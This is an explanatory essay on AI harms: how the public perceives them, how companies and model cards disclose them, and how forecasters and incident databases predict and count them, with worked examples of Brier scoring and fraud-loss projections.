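The EPA cited global warming as a danger with little public pressure behind it. To find possible AI examples, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people what might go wrong, without giving them a list of answers. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, published in April 2026, they recruited 960 Americans online in August 2025 and wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 ways such systems go wrong. Most scenarios came from recorded incidents or personal anecdotes.

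Each participant read one scenario. Half saw only the ordinary use, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe, and suggested what could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts, and judged how likely something similar was in real life.

Of the suggestions, 27.8% described poor output and 26.7% described made-up facts. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' misuse of data, although both are common in reported incidents. They seem to notice problems that they can see on the screen. People who did not use generative AI were more likely to object to how companies had collected their data.

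The sample was unusually familiar with the technology, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may have kept malicious use out of mind. People can fail to think of a harm they care about. When Pew included the misuse of personal information in a list, 70% of American adults were highly concerned about it. People may worry about data misuse but not connect it with the chatbot in front of them.

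American law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared these disclosures with what later happened. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and passages from the filings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the models' agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92.

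The researchers had company filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. For 950 of these (50%), the company did not mention that type of risk in either period. This share varied widely between types of harm.

| Type of incident | Share whose risk type the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 58% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 2% |
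| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |

A company could appear to foresee more incidents just by mentioning more types of risk. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, but they had warned of only 1%.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though for harms to society it has stayed near 100%. The test for disclosure is lenient, because a general sentence about AI errors counts as disclosure of any particular error. Companies rewrote a warning to reflect the actual incident in only 1% of cases.

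Companies may have known about the harms despite these gaps, because the law requires them to report risks to investors, not harm to victims. When criminals run deepfake investment advertisements on Facebook, the victims lose the money, and American law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. Allmendinger and colleagues propose that regulators use fines to turn such harms into financial risks for companies. The sample is also skewed, since five companies account for 76% of the incidents. OpenAI is missing because it does not file these reports, although it is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

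Developers can describe an AI model's risks before anyone uses it. Many publish models on the website Hugging Face with a "model card", a page that explains what the model does and where it fails. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest, and compared them with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

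| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Researchers came closer to the incident record on malicious use, which made up 17% of the 967 risks that an MIT team had gathered from published frameworks. But 18% of those risks were social, economic and environmental harms, which account for 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend that emphasis as forward-looking, because such harms, including job loss, develop slowly and seldom make the news.

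The 4% is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because most models on Hugging Face handle language, and the developer of a tool that sorts customer reviews has no reason to warn about cloned voices. The 22% is also a share of only the harms that journalists reported. A fairer test would count how many developers of tools that generate voices, faces or persuasive text mention fraud.

When few people worry about a harm, officials get little credit for preventing it, but the first steps may be cheap because nobody has taken them. Morgenstern suspected that the first money spent on any neglected high-risk problem does the most good, especially when it goes to research and public information, though the EPA had not tested this. For AI fraud, one such step would be for investigators to take a random sample of a few hundred investment-fraud complaints and establish in each case whether the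 criminals used AI and whether the victim had noticed. This would cost far less than a $10 million campaign, and it would replace the guess that every estimate of AI's share of fraud losses now depends on.

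## What a mismatch implies for forecasting

Spending on prevention reduces harm only in later years, so whether to base it on public worry or on the incident record depends partly on which better predicts future harms. The record might be better for predicting established harms, since most of what went wrong last year will go wrong again, but people can fear something before it has happened, so worry might be better for predicting new harms.

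### Worry and past counts as predictors

The few cases available point in different directions on whether public worry predicts harm. In the 1980s, Americans ranked global warming last among 15 environmental problems. Many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2024 elections, but researchers found no conclusive sign that they changed a major result. However, impersonation topped Pew's list of AI fears that year, and the FBI's first count of AI-linked fraud later came to $893 million. There is no earlier count, so it is unclear whether such fraud has increased.

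A proper test would measure worry about a fixed list of harms in one year and the harms themselves several years later. Seven harms would be too few, because a rank correlation across seven items has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The test would also have to account for how common each harm already was when pollsters asked. People worry about fraud partly because it is common, and it will still be common in five years, so their worry would predict it no better than last year's count would.

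Past counts can predict well when the harm is old and the counting method stays the same. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $16.6 billion in 2024, about 27% a year. Anyone who assumed in early 2025 that this pace would continue would have forecast

16.6 × √(16.6 / 10.3) = 21.1

or $21.1 billion for the year, and the total was $20.9 billion. The match owes something to luck, because growth in single years ranged from 21% to 33%. No such trend exists yet for AI-linked fraud, which has one year of data. Job cuts that employers attribute to AI have more, but they fell by 97% between May and October 2026, so a forecast would depend on the month it started from.

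### What a forecast needs before anyone can mark it

For others to be able to grade a forecast, it needs a date, a recognisable outcome, and a source that will settle whether it happened. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts that the report will grade next year. One is that an American regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal share-price move to orders from retail investors' AI agents. This can be graded because regulators publish such findings. Another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model (the numbers that make up the trained system). This is harder to grade because the victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it, and people could argue for years over whether AI led the attack.

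Small points of definition can decide whether a forecast is judged correct. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the order did not count as a restriction on initial release, though many newspaper readers would have judged the forecast correct.

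*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for questions about harms that build up from many cases: among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many of these events happen per period? Its example is the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, among those where American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

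A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matches and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that these entries covered 2 cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase in cases must come from three entries that each describe many users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. A forecast of a sixfold rise would have matched the number of entries exactly but fallen short of the estimated number of cases by a factor of at least 800.

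Few good sources exist for checking whether a forecast about AI harms came true. European Union law requires providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that authorities are not required to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on databases built from news. The OECD's monitor files forecasts as hazards, as it did with the OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), so a public prediction that AI hazards will rise may add to the count used to test it.

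### Marking two forecasters

The usual mark for a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The table shows the median answers from experts and the public to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage).

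| Forecaster | Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Member of the public | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

When an expert gives an event a higher probability than a member of the public does, the expert's forecast will score better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't, whatever the true chance was. If the true chance is 40% and the public's estimate is closer to it, the expert will still score better four times in ten. It therefore takes a long run of forecasts to tell judgement from luck.

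The score discourages exaggeration. An expert who believes an event is 62% likely can expect a score of about 0.24 by saying so, and a worse score of about 0.31 by announcing 90% to get attention.

The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at zero. In a year without a catastrophe they score 0.0001 and 0, where lower is better. If the catastrophe happens, they score 0.98 and 1, which are almost the same even though the second forecaster had called it impossible. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is better for extreme harms because it would give the first forecaster 4.6 and the second infinity.

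The differences among skilled forecasters are small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports results from ForecastBench, which gives AI models and superforecasters Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. The best AI entry run by October 2025 scored 0.102, and superforecasters led by 0.017. Based on the pace of improvement, the institute forecast parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, four months before the central estimate and well inside the interval.

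### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its analysts scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks by how much generative AI might help criminals. They then assumed growth rates for conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and the views of Deloitte's own staff. The $40 billion figure seems to come from the aggressive scenario, since the conclusion gives it as "as much as" $40 billion. The stated growth rate of 32% a year would produce $37 billion, not $40 billion.

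The forecast's wording doesn't make clear which losses would have to reach $40 billion. Its starting figure of $12.3 billion is almost everything that people reported losing to online crime in 2023, and most of those frauds presumably didn't involve generative AI. This suggests that the forecast covers all fraud and treats AI as the reason for the growth. Quartz (2024) instead described it as a forecast of banking losses.

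If Deloitte's forecast does mean all fraud reported to the FBI, it could still come true. Losses would have to grow by 38% in both 2026 and 2027, faster than in any year since 2022. At the recent average pace, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to forecast the same total for 2026 and 2028. They expect $25 billion and $35 billion if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion and $50 billion if it is rapid. Interpolating gives about $30 billion for 2027 with slow progress and $39 billion with rapid progress, so Deloitte's number is close to the rapid-progress estimate. The FBI's report for 2027, due in spring 2028, should show whether the forecast was right.

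If the forecast covers only frauds in which criminals used AI, the FBI's AI-linked total would have to grow 45-fold in two years to match it. Because victims often fail to notice AI, the data cannot rule out that the true amount is already in the billions, and they could not confirm the forecast either.

One component of Deloitte's forecast already looks too high. In the aggressive scenario, email fraud using generative AI could cost $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses from all business email fraud reported to the FBI, with or without AI, were $3.0 billion in 2025, after growing about 4% a year since 2022.

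Even a total of exactly $40 billion would not show that AI caused the losses. Showing that would require an estimate of losses without AI. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, aims to provide one. It discusses when AI's contribution to cybercrime should trigger safeguards and mentions a 10% increase as one possible threshold. Ten per cent of the FBI's 2025 total is about $2 billion, less than half of that year's rise in reported losses.

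### Why faster AI progress need not mean more harm

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, because benchmarks produce dated scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

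| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
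| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, which scores 0.64.

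The scorecard probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are, because several of its rows record the same surprise, the faster pace of progress after 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, when the actual figure was 40.7%. But the respondents missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

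Todd and most forecasters underestimated the technology, but they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Both are possible because harm depends on how much people use a system and what happens when they do, which benchmarks don't measure. Use has grown more slowly than skill, though by Todd's account it still exceeded forecasts. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. More capable AI also gives defenders better tools, and some advances, such as solving a problem in fluid dynamics, do no direct harm.

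Suppose a forecaster in 2024 saw a 20% chance of some capability arriving by 2026, and a 50% chance that, if it did, a certain harm would follow within a few months. Assuming the harm could not happen otherwise, its chance was 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The capability arrives, and six months later the harm has not. The forecaster's 20% was much too low, and there is reason to think the 50% was too high, though the harm may only be late. If the forecaster lowers the 50% to 15%, the overall forecast rises only from 10% to 15%, because the capability has already arrived.

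*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors, found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about that second step, what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The argument is weaker for harms where skill is the main obstacle. An attacker who cannot yet break into a hospital network needs only a more capable system, so the miss on Cybench matters more for forecasts of harm than the miss on mathematics.

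### What the panel expects for jobs and disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so their answers can be compared over time. Wladawsky-Berger reports that in 2025 the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some company leaders predicted overall unemployment of 10% to 20%.

The longer forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* are gloomier. If AI progress is rapid, experts expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall to AI, which is about 10 million jobs, or roughly 6% of today's payrolls. Without assuming rapid progress, they expect only the small decline that an ageing population would bring. Someone who tells Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs may therefore agree with the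 experts' forecast for rapid progress and disagree with their main one.

The public expects AI to progress more slowly than experts do and is less optimistic about its effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public's median date for AI that can reliably do an eight-hour software task was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also rates a major AI disaster less likely, so its greater pessimism does not come from expecting more powerful systems or more disasters.

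Some of the panel's forecasts will be hard to score. Experts forecast that the FBI's total for 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress is slow by 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total will be out next spring, but the right forecast to compare it with won't be clear until the scenario is settled. The forecast of a $100 billion disaster will most likely still be unresolved in 2031. Experts gave a 62% chance that one will happen by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it does, it will come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

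### Forecasting the number of incidents

Other safety fields routinely forecast incidents, but this work has barely begun in AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The simplest method is to extend a trend. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Both increases were about 55%. Five more years of that growth would bring about 3,300 incidents in 2030, nine times the 2025 total.

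In 2025, entrants in a forecasting hackathon fitted a regression to the AI Incident Database and projected six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030. Their model multiplies the expected count by a constant factor each year, gives recent years extra weight and scales up the count for the latest, incomplete year. When they tested it on 2022 to 2024, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when incidents jumped. The total for 2025 fits their projection, though this is a weak test because the model already included data from part of that year.

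These are forecasts of what editors will record. A total of 3,300 would require them to process nine incidents a day, but from May to July 2026 they added fewer than two a day. Even if harm grows as fast as predicted, the database could fall far short of the projection because its editors don't have time to record every incident.

Incident counts for recent months tend to be too low because some reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found that press reports of self-driving incidents appeared 170 days after the event on average. The curve they fitted to the delays has a median of only about 17 days, so most reports come quickly and a few come years later. By that curve, 59% of reports have appeared after 30 days and 82% after 180. If a month has three recorded incidents 30 days later, the corrected estimate is 3 / 0.59, or about five. This correction accounts for late reports but not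 for harms that are never reported.

From the corrected series, they forecast 0.8 self-driving incidents a month for the year from March 2025. The method forecasts a slowly changing average in which the newest month has less than 5% of the weight, so even a month with four incidents hardly changed the result. The 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 2.5, although, as they acknowledge, a count cannot be negative. The year had ended by the time their paper appeared, so anyone can now check the forecast against the database. Even an accurate forecast would be little evidence about road safety, because the database's incident counts barely track California's collision reports.

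### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A predicted harm may not occur because people heeded the warning and prevented it. Before 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been invented, and others that the repairs had worked.

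One remedy is to forecast the harm twice, with and without the precaution. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did this, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They judged 24 risks first assuming that organisations would carry on as before, then assuming that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, they gave five risks, including cyberattacks and weapons, more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. If governments and companies do take precautions, only the second set of forecasts can be checked against what happens, and a lack of harm would not refute the first. But this also means that outcomes would not expose forecasters who overestimated the danger, so any claim that precautions prevented harm needs separate evidence.

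The best evidence comes from places that took less precaution. Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States on the year 2000 problem and also had few failures, which favours the sceptics. The comparison is imperfect because both countries used much software that its makers had already repaired. For AI, researchers could compare American states that restrict AI campaign advertisements with states that do not, if they account for other differences between them.

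Comparing the same place before and after an event is less reliable. Abraham and colleagues looked at 17 events in the history of self-driving cars. They expected eight to reduce incidents and nine to increase them, but the database's count moved in the opposite direction after four events in each group. None of the changes was statistically significant. Companies also react too quickly for this method. Uber stopped its tests within nine days of the death in Tempe, so the months after the crash include both the alarm and the response to it.

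Mengesha and colleagues suggest that safeguards are probably working when exposure rises and harm per unit of exposure falls. This is a sensible first check where the harm counts do not depend on press coverage.

If a danger is real, there should also be evidence of people trying to cause the harm. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and tried to make abuse images from it show demand for such images. Meta's count of refused requests for pictures of American candidates is weaker evidence without data on how many of the people making them were serious or went on to use another tool.

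Near misses are events that one remaining safeguard, or luck, kept from causing harm. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them. Of 100 attempts, ten get past the first, one gets past the second, and there is a one-in-ten chance that any gets past all three. The harm will probably never appear on record, but ten breaches of the first safeguard and one of the second will, if somebody is counting. Those breaches are evidence that the danger is real, because an imaginary danger would produce none. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, so an attacker who beats one has a better chance against the next, and the true risk would be higher than this calculation suggests.

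Companies hold most records of near misses and have little reason to publish them. Abraham and colleagues propose shielding companies from some legal liability if they disclose these records. Aviation authorities have long run similar schemes, which give pilots some protection from punishment when they report their own mistakes.
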